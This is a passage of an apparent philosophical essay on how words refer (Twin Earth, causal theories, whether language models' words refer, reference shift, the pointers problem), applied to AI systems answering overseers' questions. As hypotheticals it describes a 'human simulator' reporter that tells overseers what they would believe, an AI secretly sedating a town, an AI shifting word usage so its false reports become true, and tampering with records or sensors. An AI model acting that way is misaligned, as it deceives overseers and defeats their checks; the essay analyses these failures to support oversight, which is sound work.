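2. Net happiness regulates "good" on Earth, and passing Kant's test regulates it on Moral Twin Earth.
3. So "good" refers to different properties on the two planets.
4. If so, when an Earthling calls a kind lie "good" and a Twin Earthling denies that it is good, they are talking past each other, as Oscar and Twin Oscar would be about "water".
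5. But they are not talking past each other. They disagree about whether the lie is good.
6. So the supposition is false.

The fifth line is an intuition, and one group of respondents accepts it. David Copp explored ways for a defender of a theory like Boyd's to accommodate it. Such a defender can say that two words can be good translations of each other without referring to the same property, as long as they play the same role in people's lives. In *Copping out on moral twin earth*, Horgan and Timmons (2000) replied that Copp's efforts only made the difficulty plainer.

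Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, argues that the intuition isn't evidence. When Putnam asks whether XYZ is water, we answer by using our own word "water", but Horgan and Timmons ask whether our word means the same as a word in an invented language that nobody speaks. Someone can use "elm" perfectly well without being able to tell which similarities in use would make a foreign word mean the same. Dowell adds that children learn moral words long before they could have a field linguist's skill at comparing languages.

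Dowell's reply seems right about what competence in a language involves, but removing an objection to the causal account doesn't show that the account is true. *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* (2024) also develops an argument about one person's own concepts, which might avoid the reply. In the causal account's favor, the Earthling and the Twin Earthling could still be in conflict even if their words referred to different properties, because one would want to tell the lie and the other would want to prevent it. The intuition in the fifth line may reflect that conflict.

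Väyrynen instead denies that Boyd's theory has the implication in the third line, because Boyd counts causal regulation only if it makes people's moral beliefs more accurate. This condition matters for translation because the majority rule works badly for moral words. Most people in a society may approve of slavery for centuries, and an AI that took the majority of their uses of "good" as correct would conclude that they were right to approve of it.

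### One word, two kinds of harm

Suppose an AI studies how people use "harm" in two communities. It finds that the word is regulated by suffering in the northern community and by loss of control over one's own life in the southern one. Injuries, robberies and imprisonment usually involve both, and judging by either property gives the same answer in 960 of 1,000 recorded cases. The AI then considers secretly putting a mild sedative in a town's water, which would make people content and obedient. An overseer asks whether the plan would harm them.

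| View | What the AI should report |
|---|---|
| Causal regulation, as Horgan and Timmons state it | "No" to a northern overseer, "yes" to a southern one |
| The same, with translation by role | The same answers, with a warning that the other community applies the word differently |
| Boyd's theory, as Väyrynen reads it | No verdict until the AI knows which property, if either, people's judgements are becoming more accurate about |
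| Horgan and Timmons's own view | The communities disagree about harm, and the causes of their usage don't show who is right |
| Dowell's view | No verdict from intuition alone; the AI needs evidence about how people communicate with the word |
| Human simulator | "No" to both, since everyone would look well |

Only the human simulator's answer is clearly unacceptable, because it would be the same if the overseers had no idea what was in the water. On all the other views, the AI can describe the sedative and its effects before anyone decides whether to call them harm. Because these communities are real in the story, the AI can also get evidence that Moral Twin Earth can't provide. If northerners hear southern arguments about the sedative and say they had been wrong about harm, that suggests the two communities were talking about the same thing all along. If they say "Oh, that's what *you*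 call harm", that suggests they were talking about different things.

"Harm" may also be easier to handle than "good". Some theories explain moral value through human responses, and *Problems for moral twin earth arguments* defends them against a related objection. It argues that the objection fails if such a theory applies to more basic notions, such as harm and benefit, instead of moral value itself.

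The two properties give different results in only 4% of the recorded cases. But a search for harmless plans would tend to select such cases, because a plan that leaves people comfortable but powerless scores perfectly if "harm" means suffering.

### When causal history matters

Chalmers, in *Twenty-First Excursus*, offers a test that separates "water" from words that don't depend on samples. He calls a word *Twin-Earthable* if a speaker could use it to refer to one thing while a twin in different surroundings used the corresponding word to refer to another. The twin must have the same conscious experiences and a mind that works in the same way. Neither speaker may defer to other people about what the word refers to, because cases like Burge's might otherwise let almost any word pass, even "zero".

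Names and natural-kind words such as "water" are Twin-Earthable. Chalmers sees no reason to think that "friend", "action", "conscious", "cause" or "two" are, at least in their core uses. The number two, for example, has no hidden nature that we could discover by examining samples. By Horgan and Timmons's intuition, "good" and "harm" would not be Twin-Earthable either, but on the causal account they would be.

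For a word that isn't Twin-Earthable, the AI needs to know how a competent speaker would apply the word *if she knew all the relevant facts*. It doesn't need to know what people were in contact with when they learned it. Suppose the owner considers one of her guards a friend, but he has been working for the thief from the start. If asked whether he is her friend, she would say "yes", and so would a human simulator. She would take it back if she learned the truth, so the AI should say "no".

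Baggio and Murphy argue for a broader version of this limit in *On the referential capacity of language models*. They say that externalist theories cover an important but narrow class of words, and that "democracy", "love" and "mathematics" trace back to concepts rather than to things in the world. This objection to the causal procedure is partly right. Nobody ever gave "democracy" its meaning by pointing to a sample and intending the word for whatever shared its inner constitution, so searching past governments for such a sample is unlikely to help.

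But a concept can determine what a word applies to without being what the word is about. When the army overthrew Chile's elected government in 1973, democracy ended there, although Chileans still had the concept. An AI asked whether a country is still a democracy should use the concept to decide what to check, then check whether the elections are free. If it only checked whether citizens still believed they lived in a democracy, a government could pass the test by controlling the news.

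### What an overseer would ask

The questions that people would put to an AI depend on causal history to very different degrees.

| Question | What settles the meaning of its main word |
|---|---|
| Is the diamond on the pedestal? Is there a virus in the air? | The nature of past samples |
| Is that a camera? | The purposes of makers and users |
| Was it theft? Did she consent? | A community's rules, which may mention someone's state of mind |
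| Are there two people inside? Did the AI cause the fire? | How a fully informed speaker would apply the word |
| Are the people unharmed? Is this a good outcome? | Disputed |

The last row contains the question that matters most for safety. Often the choice of theory makes no difference to the answer. If a video shows people laughing in a building where everyone is dead, no theory of "harm" permits the answer "unharmed". Christiano and colleagues' restriction to narrow elicitation, which covers only clear cases, relies on there being many failures like this one.

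Overseers can also replace the disputed word with a list of plainer questions. Is everyone alive? Has anyone broken a bone, or taken a drug without knowing it? Can they leave? Did they agree to this beforehand? The second question rules out the sedative, whether or not it counts as harm. A stricter rule would let the AI say "unharmed" only if nothing that happened counts as harm on any reading, but that would rule out vaccinations, since needles hurt. Overseers would have to decide how much pain is acceptable and for what benefit, and they can't settle that with an account of how "harm" got its referent.

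The list protects people only against harms that someone thought to include. Suppose an AI spends a year talking people out of their ambitions in friendly conversations. Everyone is alive, uninjured, free to leave and glad to have agreed to talk. Every answer on the list is reassuring, but the overseer still needs to know whether the AI has harmed these people.

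## When words pass through AI systems

When an overseer asks an AI about harm or about a diamond, the words in the answer may come from a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A model that has learned only from text has never been in causal contact with a diamond, so it isn't obvious that its word "diamond" refers to anything. People also learn words from AI output, and they may apply those words to different things than their parents did.

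### Ants, Luke and Peano

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that a lack of contact with something does not by itself prevent words from referring to it. They imagine a picnic at which ants happen to form the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, just as a text message with the same sentence arrives from Luke, who is taking a logic class. Luke has said something false about Peano, since Gödel proved the theorem, but the ants haven't said anything about anyone.

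Suppose Luke knows of Peano only from an article consisting of that one false sentence. As in Kripke's Gödel case, his only belief about the man is true of someone else. The description "the man whose contemporaries called him 'Peano'" doesn't determine whom Luke refers to either, because he would still refer to Peano if their contemporaries had called both men "Georg Kreisel". Luke differs from the ants because his use of the name traces back to Peano through other people's uses of it.

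Now suppose a language model learns from the same article and produces the same sentence. A sceptic might argue:

1. A language model receives only strings of symbols.
2. The form of a string doesn't determine what it refers to.
3. So a language model's words don't refer.

Mandelkern and Linzen reply that people used the strings in the training text to refer to things, and that this history can fix what the strings refer to even if the model has no access to it. Luke, similarly, can use "Peano" to refer to Peano without knowing the name's history.

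Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge that this defeats the sceptic's argument but doesn't establish that the model's words refer. They think the answer depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers in the right way. The model does converse with people in apparently ordinary ways, which counts in favour of its belonging. They compare it with an imaginary person, Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and whose only contact with the world is a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. If Izzy learned to hold conversations on the screen, most people would presumably accept that he could talk about Peano. But Izzy is a person and can form intentions, so his case helps more with the worry about isolation than with any worry about what a model can intend.

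### The intention to keep the reference

Intentions matter because Kripke requires each new speaker in the chain of communication to intend to keep the word's reference. In the 2025 reply *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag therefore objects that a causal link from Peano to the model's output is not enough. Mandelkern and Linzen had anticipated this objection. They argue that speakers don't need explicit thoughts about reference, since small children refer to things without having any. At most, speakers need an implicit intention to go along with the community, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a language model can have one.

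Ostertag also considers a view on which a word's history fixes its referent, without any role for intentions. The history of "water" can explain why it refers to H2O and not to XYZ, since XYZ played no part in that history. But it can't explain why "water" doesn't refer to oxygen, because every sample of water contained oxygen too, and he argues that an explanation has to cite a difference between the two candidates. Appealing to chemists, who don't call pure oxygen "water", is of limited help, because someone has to know which of their uses to defer to. A chemist who wants a warm water bath will accept ordinary water, while one running a study sensitive to isotopes means something narrower.

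This is the qua problem again, and it arises for people as much as for machines. If people have some way of settling which kind "water" names, a model that borrows their word might borrow the result. On Devitt and Sterelny's hybrid theory, for example, only the people who ground a word need the thought that selects the kind. Ostertag's example therefore shows that history alone doesn't fully explain reference, but the obstacle specific to models is the need for an intention to borrow. Ostertag accepts that nothing in principle would stop models' words from referring if models had such intentions, or if reference didn't require deference to other speakers, but he doubts that either condition holds.

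Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further. In one of their examples, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and understands her accordingly. They judge that she has still said something false, because she meant the animal. They conclude that a speaker's intentions help determine what her words mean, and argue that language models have no suitable intentions:

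- The model receives text in chunks called tokens, which often don't match whole words, and the same vector (a list of numbers) encodes "bat" in both senses.
- Training rewards the model for predicting tokens, whatever they are about.
- The same type of network can process proteins or brain scans, so nothing in it indicates that its vectors stand for language at all.

They explain the apparent meaning of a model's output as *ersatz meaning*. Readers in effect pretend that a competent speaker wrote the text, as they might with an ant's trail that happened to look like writing.

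Their argument about "bat" is weaker than it looks, because a word has a single fixed vector only when it enters the network, and later layers combine that vector with the word's context. Mandelkern and Linzen cite experiments on BERT, an earlier language model, in which the internal vectors for an ambiguous word clustered by sense.

A model can distinguish two senses of a word without intending either. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves give a modest account of implicit intentions, as connections from internal representations to behaviour. On this account, Sita intends the animal because a thought containing her concept of the animal explains what she says. Similarly, a model could mean diamonds by "diamond" if some internal state represented diamonds and explained its use of the word. Developers can test whether a state explains the model's use of the word by intervening on that state,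 but they need a theory of what internal states represent to tell whether it represents diamonds.

Cappelen and Dever offer such a theory, but theirs doesn't require intentions, because they regard that requirement as biased towards human speakers. They treat the information that a system associates with a name as a file. The file is about whatever was the dominant causal source of that information during training, even if most of it is false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the dominant source of what a bank's model has learned under that name, then when the model gives another Muhammad his credit score, its words would refer to the boxer. This is a serious problem for a system with one file per name, but a model that uses context to distinguish different Muhammads could have a file for each.

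### Names that models invent

A photocopy has no intentions, but the words on it can still refer. If a page about Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, extend this to sentences that nobody has written before. They describe a simple program that takes a sentence from its data and swaps the name in it for another. If it produces "Plato was born in 1564", the sentence is false but meaningful, because the program preserves the reference of the name and the structure of the sentence. They think language models do something similar on a larger scale, since models produce intelligible text when trained on it but would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

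Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that if people had spoken a language with the same syntax and statistics as English but very different meanings, the model would have learned the same weights. An externalist can accept this, because Oscar and Twin Oscar also have the same internal states, yet their word "water" refers to different liquids.

A model's use of a new name is harder to explain as copying. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and describe the person's life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, served on the Committee of Public Safety during the Terror and was executed. Starlight seems to be Robespierre, but if the model invented the name as asked, nobody had used it for him before. They suggest a still harder case, in which no earlier text could refer to the things being named.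 A model would draw a new picture out of text characters, name its parts and then describe the picture.

Someone who denies that models have intentions might look for a human intention behind the new name. Lederman and Mahowald consider the intentions of the people who gave feedback in training, the model's creators, the author of the prompt and the reader, and find problems with each. For instance, a random generator could have produced the prompt. It also isn't enough that a reader can learn from the output. Frogs might evolve to croak before rain with a sound like the word "rain", and listeners could learn about the weather from them, but the frogs wouldn't be using an English word.

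They conclude that invented names are some evidence that models have intentions, in the thin sense that attributing intentions to models explains their behaviour well. They also have some sympathy for the view that the invented names don't refer.

If an AI's ontology contains kinds that people have never named, it might well invent words for them. Suppose a reporter calls a certain flaw in crystals a "trell" and labels 50 stones as having one. If reference requires an intention that the reporter lacks, "trell" may refer to nothing at first. But once the vault's owner looks at the 50 stones and says she wants no more trells, she has grounded the word herself. We can then apply the causal standard by looking for what the 50 stones share, whether or not the reporter has the required intention.

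### Why a yes leaves translation open

Suppose language models' words do refer, so that "diamond" in a reporter's output means what it means when the owner says it. Consider three reporters in the scene where a thief has taken the diamond and tampered with the camera.

| Reporter | What "diamond" refers to | What the answer depends on | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recording that always plays "The diamond is there" | diamonds | nothing in the scene | "yes" |
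| Human simulator | diamonds | B, what the human believes | "yes" |
| Direct translator | diamonds | D, whether the diamond is there | "no" |

All three use "diamond" to refer to the same thing, but only one gives the right answer. The human simulator's "yes" is false because its word "diamond" refers to diamonds. If its "diamond is there" meant "people believe the diamond is there", the answer would be true. So the owner can use a theory of what the output refers to to learn what would make an answer true, but not which internal variable produced it.

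The same gap appears in the credit-scoring network, where Cappelen and Dever treat the assessors' labels as a kind of baptism. They also discuss mislabelled cases, and whether the anchor is the property itself or whatever the labeller thinks has it. These alternatives correspond to D and B in the vault model.

Suppose the assessors marked down 50 reliable borrowers among 1,000 applicants because of where they lived. By the majority rule, the labels are about creditworthiness and those 50 are mistakes. If the network's output inherits that referent, Lucie's score of 550 is a claim about her creditworthiness and may be false. If the output refers to the assessors' opinions instead, 550 could be an accurate report of their prejudice. Lucie has grounds for complaint on the first reading, but adopting it doesn't make the network's scores more accurate.

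### How "Madagascar" moved

A word's referent can also change as the word passes between speakers, even when they all intend to keep it the same. The standard example is Evans's case of Madagascar, which Michaelson (2022) retells in slightly simplified form in *The Vagaries of Reference*. Sailors used "Madagascar" for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo picked up the name from them and intended to use it as they did, but came to believe the place was an island. European mapmakers who relied on his book then drew a large island off the coast and labelled it "Madagascar". Around 1500, a storm or some other accident took the Portuguese captain Diogo Dias off course, and he came upon an island where his map showed one.

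He and his crew first called the island Saint Lawrence, and the name Madagascar, which was on the maps, became attached to it later. In the simplified version, he calls it Madagascar at once. Burgess (2014), in *Madagascar Revisited*, places the decisive shift in the sixteenth century. Today the name plainly refers to the island, although an unbroken chain of well-meaning speakers leads back to the mainland.

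Evans concluded that a name refers to the *dominant source* of the information that speakers associate with it. In another of his examples, a young man nicknamed "Turnip" leaves his village. Fifty years later a hermit settles nearby, and the few old villagers who remember Turnip mistake the hermit for him. Younger villagers learn the name from them. Everything the young know about "Turnip" comes from the hermit, so for them the name refers to him, while the old villagers' memories still come mainly from the man who left. Cappelen and Dever use the same idea to explain how one of an AI's files could come to be about a different thing.

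Devitt kept the causal chain but allowed a name to be grounded many times. Each time Dias's crew saw the island and said "Madagascar", they added a grounding that competed with the old ones on the mainland. After enough of these, the name comes to refer to the island, but for a period before that it has no definite referent. Michaelson objects that this is like an election with no rule for how much each vote counts. If the old groundings count heavily, the crew could have spent months on the island saying false and irrelevant things about the mainland.

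Under his own proposal, *Futurism*, whether a use of a name was a baptism or a mistake depends partly on later events. Louis Armstrong's improvised singing on "Heebie Jeebies" began a style of music only because other musicians took it up. Similarly, the first use of a name for something new was an unintended baptism if people go on to use the name that way regularly, and a mistake if they don't.

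What an individual speaker's words refer to can change too. In a case modelled on Burge's work, a hermit named Olop lives on Madagascar until someone moves him in his sleep to an exact duplicate of the island on Twin Earth. He never finds out. Michaelson reports the usual judgement that Olop's "Madagascar" refers to the old island at first and to the new one only after quite some time. Philosophers call this *slow switching*. This judgement is hard to reconcile with the idea that Dias's first use already referred to the new island. Michaelson prefers to say that a confused speaker takes part in the old and new practices at once, so his words can have a referent relative to each.

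### An AI labels the stones

The same thing could happen to "diamond" if people came to learn the word mostly from an AI. Suppose people have grounded the word in real diamonds 100,000 times when an AI begins to label photographs of stones. They then make 10,000 new groundings a year. In the first year, 10% of these come from the AI's photographs, and the share rises by 10 percentage points a year until it reaches 90% in year 9, where it stays. The rest come from handling real diamonds.

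The AI's category is slightly too wide, because it includes moissanite as well as diamond. But moissanite is cheap and online shops are full of it, so it makes up 90% of the stones in the photographs. Each photograph counts as a grounding because it puts the viewer in causal contact with a stone. (A generated image would not, since there is no stone behind it. People who learned "diamond" only from generated images would be in the position of those who knew Madagascar only from a map.)

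The last column of the table shows what happens if each grounding loses a tenth of its weight every year.

| Year | AI's share of that year's groundings | AI's share of all groundings so far | Moissanite's share of all groundings | Moissanite's share if old groundings fade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 50% | 10% | 9% | 12% |
| 10 | 90% | 27% | 24% | 36% |
| 20 | 90% | 48% | 43% | 65% |
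| 40 | 90% | 65% | 58% | 79% |

To apply Devitt's theory, we need a rule for counting votes, and we use a simple majority for illustration. For Evans's theory, we assume that each grounding contributes equally to what a learner knows about "diamond". The two theories then give very different dates.

| Theory | When the referent changes |
|---|---|
| A single baptism fixes it for good | never |
| "Almost all" samples, meaning at least 90%, must share a nature | no single referent from year 6 |
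| Devitt's groundings, all with equal weight | year 27 |
| Devitt's groundings, with fading | year 14 |
| Evans's dominant source, for someone who learns the word that year | year 6 |
| Slow switching, for someone who learned it before year 0 | after "quite some time" |
| Futurism | depends on what people do later |

On Evans's theory, a grandmother and a granddaughter could use "diamond" for different minerals in the same conversation, like the old and young villagers. Under the rule that requires 90%, the word never gains a new referent, because moissanite makes up at most 81% of any year's groundings.

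When the counting rules do imply a shift in reference, they make "diamond" refer only to moissanite, even though the AI and everyone who learned from it kept applying the word to diamonds too. It would be more sensible to say that the word had come to cover two minerals, as "jade" does. Counting samples can show that a word's reference has changed without showing what the word now refers to.

Experts could also prevent the shift. If jewellers still test stones and their customers still defer to them, the AI's labels for moissanite are errors, no matter how many photographs it labels. The referent could shift if people start asking the AI instead of jewellers.

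The timeline is invented, and the best-known real changes are much milder. Words that chatbots favour, such as "delve", have become more common in scientific abstracts, but this doesn't show that the words refer to anything new.

### Making a report true by changing the word

Suppose a thief replaces the owner's diamond with moissanite in year 0, and the reporter says there is a diamond on the pedestal. The report is false. If the reporter repeats the sentence in year 40, it may be true in the sense most people then give to "diamond", even though the owner's diamond is still missing.

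An AI could bring this about without planning to. Suppose developers test it each year on 1,000 stones, of which 50 are moissanite, and it calls all of them diamonds. In year 0, human labellers who know gems well reject the 50, so the AI agrees with them 95% of the time. By year 40, the labellers have learned from the AI's photographs and reject only 5. Agreement has risen to 99.5%, although the AI still gives the same answers. A training process that rewards agreement would reward the AI for teaching the labellers its own mistake.

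Futurism would be a dangerous standard for an AI that does plan. If later practice decides whether an early label was a mistake or an unintended baptism, an AI could try to make its false past reports true by making sure others adopted its usage. Michaelson's preferred version reduces this danger, because the reports would be true relative to the new practice but still false relative to the old one. But the owner would then have to say which practice she wanted the AI to follow.

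### Fixing the referent at a date

Michaelson rejects a thesis he calls *Retrospection*, that nothing after an utterance helps determine what its words refer to. Even if he is right about names in ordinary language, developers can adopt the thesis as a rule for a reporter. They could go further and fix the referent of "diamond" by the groundings that existed before the AI labelled its first photograph. In the example, all 100,000 of those groundings were in diamonds, and nothing people learn from the AI in the next 40 years can add moissanite to them.

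The rule has several costs:

- *It blocks changes that people have accepted.* With a date of 1200, a traveller who asked about the weather in Madagascar would get a forecast for the mainland.
- *It leaves out new words.* "Trell" would have no referent, because nobody had grounded it by then.
- *It can misread the person asking.* A customer born in year 20 who asks for a diamond ring may be perfectly happy with moissanite.
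- *It suits some words badly.* If developers fixed "consent" by the rules that a hospital followed in 1950, later improvements in those rules wouldn't count.

The natural date for interpreting an instruction is the day someone gives it. If the owner told the AI in year 0 to keep her diamond safe, later changes in how other people use the word don't change its job. Questions are harder, because she normally wants an answer in the sense she gives the word when she asks. If the AI has slowly switched her own usage, she won't notice, just as Olop doesn't.

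Instead of choosing a date, developers could leave out any grounding that depends on the AI. By year 40, 176,000 of the 500,000 groundings come from handling stones, all of them diamonds, so "diamond" would keep its referent. People could still change what it refers to among themselves. But someone who learned the word from photographs may later handle a stone in a shop, call it a diamond and teach the word to her children. Tracing the AI's influence through a few generations of such speakers would be very difficult. The rule would also exclude cases where the AI was right, such as when it used a better instrument to correct a jeweller's mistake.

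A reporter can avoid some of these problems by giving both answers: "It isn't what you called a diamond when you bought the vault, but many people would call it one now." To do that, it needs reliable evidence of what the old samples were. Fixing a date prevents the AI from changing the history that determines what the word refers to, but the AI could still tamper with records of that history. Developers could keep stones from before the first photograph, since altering an archive doesn't change what the stones are made of, but they would have to keep the stones out of the AI's control.

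## Are human concepts tied to the world or to human models?

An archive of old stones protects the referent of "diamond" only if those stones fix the referent. On a rival view they don't, because a human concept is a variable in a human's model of the world and need not correspond to anything outside that model. An AI would then have to learn what the owner means by "diamond" by studying how she thinks rather than the stones jewellers have sold.

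On this view, the owner's concept is a *latent variable*, which she infers and never observes directly. She sees light from the monitor and infers the diamond from it. She infers trees, thieves and other people's moods in the same way, and her model may also include things that don't exist, such as ghosts.

### The pointers problem

In 2020, the alignment researcher John Wentworth used this view to pose what he called the *pointers problem*. He represents a person as an ideal agent with a causal model of the world. The model's variables X include the few things she observes and many more that she infers, called latent variables. Her utility function u scores each possible state of those variables by how much she would like it, and she chooses the action with the highest expected utility, E[u(X)]. Wentworth asks which functions of which variables, if any, in the world or in someone else's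 model correspond to her latent variables. An AI needs to know this in order to help her, because her utility function takes her latent variables as inputs.

People care about how things are, not just about how they seem. Suppose the owner pays a company to engrave her name on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. If a technician removes the plaque just before the launch, she won't get what she wanted, even though she will never find out. But she doesn't care about the position of every atom, and people valued friends and trees long before anyone knew about atoms. She values the actual state of the things in her model of the world, and some of those things may not exist.

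Wentworth's example is the happiness of ghosts. Someone who values it wants ghosts to *be* happy, and doesn't just want to believe they are. If there are no ghosts, it isn't clear what an AI should do for her. He concludes that talk of a person's values "actually being satisfied" is a type error, the programming term for giving a function the wrong kind of input, such as a word where it needs a number. This person's utility function takes the happiness of ghosts as an input, and the world doesn't contain that input.

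This seems too strong as a claim about all human values. Programmers often fix a type error by converting the input, and a correspondence between the person's variables and the world would provide such a conversion. Wentworth himself expects some concepts to have one. Trees, for example, form a pattern that recurs all over the earth, and even an alien with a very different model could notice that studying one tree gives information about others. It is hard to say in general which concepts have such a counterpart in the world and how to find it. Without an answer, an AI may predict badly if it adopts the person's model, and may have no inputs for her utility function if it uses its own.

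### Ontological crises

An earlier version of the problem involves only one agent, which replaces its own model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, says that an agent faces an *ontological crisis* when its old goal may not be well defined in its new ontology. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model, the new model may not include atoms at all. Its designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, but de Blanc rejects this because the designers care about the room, and the agent might manipulate the sensors.

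He looks instead for a map φ from states of the new model to states of the old one. If U₀ is the old utility function, the new one is

U₁ = U₀ ∘ φ,

which means that the agent translates a new state into the old model and then looks up its utility. (φ can return probabilities over several old states.) To find φ, a program pairs it with a map in the other direction and adjusts both until each model can simulate the other as closely as possible. If we translate a state, apply an action and translate back, we should get roughly what the first model predicts. The models should also agree about what the sensors will show.

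De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent thinks the corridor has four cells and wants to be in the rightmost one. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Then it discovers that there are five cells. In the best of 10 runs, the program matched the new ends to the old ends, the second new cell to the second old one, and the fourth new cell to the third old one. It split the new middle cell almost evenly between the second and third old cells. The right end keeps its utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0, as most people would expect.

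The result is less satisfactory if we change the goal to standing in the third old cell. The fourth new cell then gets a utility of 1 and the middle one gets 0.496. The middle cell gets this value because the old model had no cell there, so the old goal didn't specify whether standing there would count, and not because of any uncertainty about where the agent is.

De Blanc also requires φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how anyone has labelled their states. His method therefore can't use a word's history, so it couldn't tell the owner's vault from her neighbour's identical one. He ends by noting that people go through ontological crises too, and suggests finding out how they reinterpret their values.

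### Two owners with one model

Externalists can argue that a person's model doesn't settle what she is asking. Twin Earth supports this for water, and we can construct a similar case with two vault owners:

1. Two owners in different countries have exactly the same internal model, with the same variables and the same probabilities.
2. In the first country, people have always applied "diamond" to a crystal of carbon. In the second, they have always applied it to moissanite.
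3. A piece of moissanite lies on each owner's pedestal, and each owner asks, "Is there a diamond on the pedestal?"
4. The true answer is "no" in the first country and "yes" in the second.
5. If an owner's model and the stone on her pedestal together settled the true answer, both owners would get the same one.
6. So the true answer also depends on something else.

A defender of the latent-variable view might deny the fourth line. If the owners' model counts anything hard, clear and brilliant as a diamond, both answers are "yes". But few people's models of diamonds seem to work this way. An owner who learns that a jeweller sold her an imitation asks for her money back, because she wants a genuine diamond. Her model allows for two stones that look alike to her but differ inside. It doesn't specify what makes a stone genuine, so something outside her head has to determine that.

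The defender could instead accept the fourth line and include the owners' surroundings in the model, as a description theorist can for Twin Earth. Both owners might think of a diamond as "the kind of stone that jewellers here call a diamond". Concepts would still be variables in models, but the AI would have to examine jewellers' stones as well as the owner's thoughts. Wentworth's question allows this, since he asks what the owner's variable corresponds to, and the causal standard is one possible answer.

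### Two internalist replies

The linguist Noam Chomsky doubts that composition settles what "water" applies to, even on Earth. Suppose someone fills a cup from a tap and dips a tea bag into it. It is now a cup of tea. Suppose a second cup is filled from a tap whose reservoir has had tea added as a purifier. Chomsky calls this a cup of water, even if a chemist couldn't tell the contents of the two cups apart. On his view, people refer to things by using words in light of their interests and purposes, and there is no further relation between the word and a kind of stuff for a science of language to study.

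The example is a good objection to any rule that applies "water" to whatever has the right composition, but it gives less support to the claim that concepts depend only on people's models. The difference between the cups is that someone put a tea bag in one and tea in the other's reservoir. Those are facts about the liquids' past, and a drinker who didn't see the tea bag could be wrong about what she was drinking. An AI would need her model to learn that origin matters, but it would have to look at the world to find out where each liquid came from.

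Gabriel Segal, a philosopher who defends internalism about thoughts, argues from kind words that refer to nothing. Applied to "ghost", the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Beliefs about ghosts explain some of what people do, such as lighting incense or avoiding a house at night, so "ghost" expresses a concept.
2. There are no ghosts, so the concept doesn't get its content from contact with them.
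3. If ghosts existed on another planet, and people there had the same internal states, the same concept would explain the same behaviour.
4. So the content of a kind concept doesn't depend on whether the kind exists.
5. "Water" is no different, so Oscar and Twin Oscar shared a concept in 1700, and it applied to both H2O and XYZ.

The first two lines are hard to deny, but the last doesn't follow from them. The word "here" helps to explain behaviour in the same way everywhere, even though it refers to a different place depending on where it is said. Externalists can also say that a kind word refers to the kind at its source if there is one, and otherwise has a meaning but no referent. Internalists may find this division arbitrary, because speakers can't tell by introspection which sort of word they are using. That matters for a theory of what speakers think, but less for a translator, who can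 investigate whether there is a kind at the source.

### Ghosts, water and the vault

A woman who believes her grandmother's ghost is happy asks the first question in the table. The brewer of 1700 asks the second, about a flask of XYZ. The vault's owner asks the third after a thief has taken her diamond and tampered with the camera.

| Question | Causal standard | Latent-variable view | Human simulator |
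|---|---|---|---|
| Is my grandmother's ghost happy? | "Ghost" probably has no referent | Nothing corresponds to her variable | "Yes" |
| Is there water in the flask? | "No" | Depends on the brewer's model | "Yes" |
| Is there a diamond on the pedestal? | "No" | "No" | "Yes" |

Both views reject the human simulator's answer in the vault example. The owner's utility depends on D, whether the diamond is there, not on B, whether she believes it is. She has to rely on her estimate of D to make decisions, but she doesn't want an AI to raise that estimate in ways that make the diamond less likely to be there.

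Wentworth illustrates the danger with an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. Some of these worlds include a genocide in a country that rarely makes the news. She ranks a world low if she notices mass graves in the pictures, but usually she doesn't. The AI may conclude that she only objects to genocides that people report.

People have no beliefs to report about many of the things they value. Wentworth compares a person's model of the world to a program that calculates a variable only when it is needed. A person can care whether a stranger in Mumbai is happy without ever having thought about him. His happiness is still a possible input to her utility function, even though she has never estimated it.

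The views may differ about the brewer. The answer is "no" if her model includes a blank for whatever makes river water water, since something in the Thames fills that blank, and "yes" if she would count anything that boils, brews and quenches thirst. On the latent-variable view, Kripke and Searle are disagreeing about what was in her head. The AI could look for evidence, such as how she treats a liquid that passes all her tests but that a chemist claims to have made from something else. But nobody can read her model directly, and her choices may not reveal all of it. For example, they don't show how much she values people she can't affect. A translator who accepts the causal standard has an easier task here, because testing river water is simpler than working out a brewer's model.

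Ghosts are a harder case for the causal standard than the table suggests. Suppose the AI has 1,000 reports of ghosts, and traces 400 of them to creaking timber, 300 to dreams, 200 to draughts and 100 to pranks. These causes share no nature, so "ghost" has no referent. But suppose 950 of the reports came from sleep paralysis, in which people wake up unable to move and often sense a presence in the room. The majority rule would then imply that "ghost" refers to episodes of sleep paralysis, and that ghosts exist. If a widow asked whether there was a ghost in her bedroom last night, the AI might say "yes" because she had an episode of sleep paralysis, and she would think her dead husband had visited her.

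Few people would accept that translation. A hybrid theory can exclude it by requiring a ghost to be a dead person. The latent-variable view excludes it too, because an episode of sleep paralysis can't be happy or remember a marriage. This seems to be an advantage of looking at the role a concept plays in someone's model, at least for words whose users are badly wrong about what they have encountered.

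Concepts that cover two kinds give a more mixed result. For a carver who means by "jade" any tough, beautiful stone that takes fine detail, one variable covers both nephrite and jadeite, despite their different natures. Newton's "mass" is harder, because relativity has no single quantity that fits everything he believed about it. Examining his model won't reveal one, so the latent-variable view needs something like partial reference just as much as the causal standard does.

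### When one model determines another's variables

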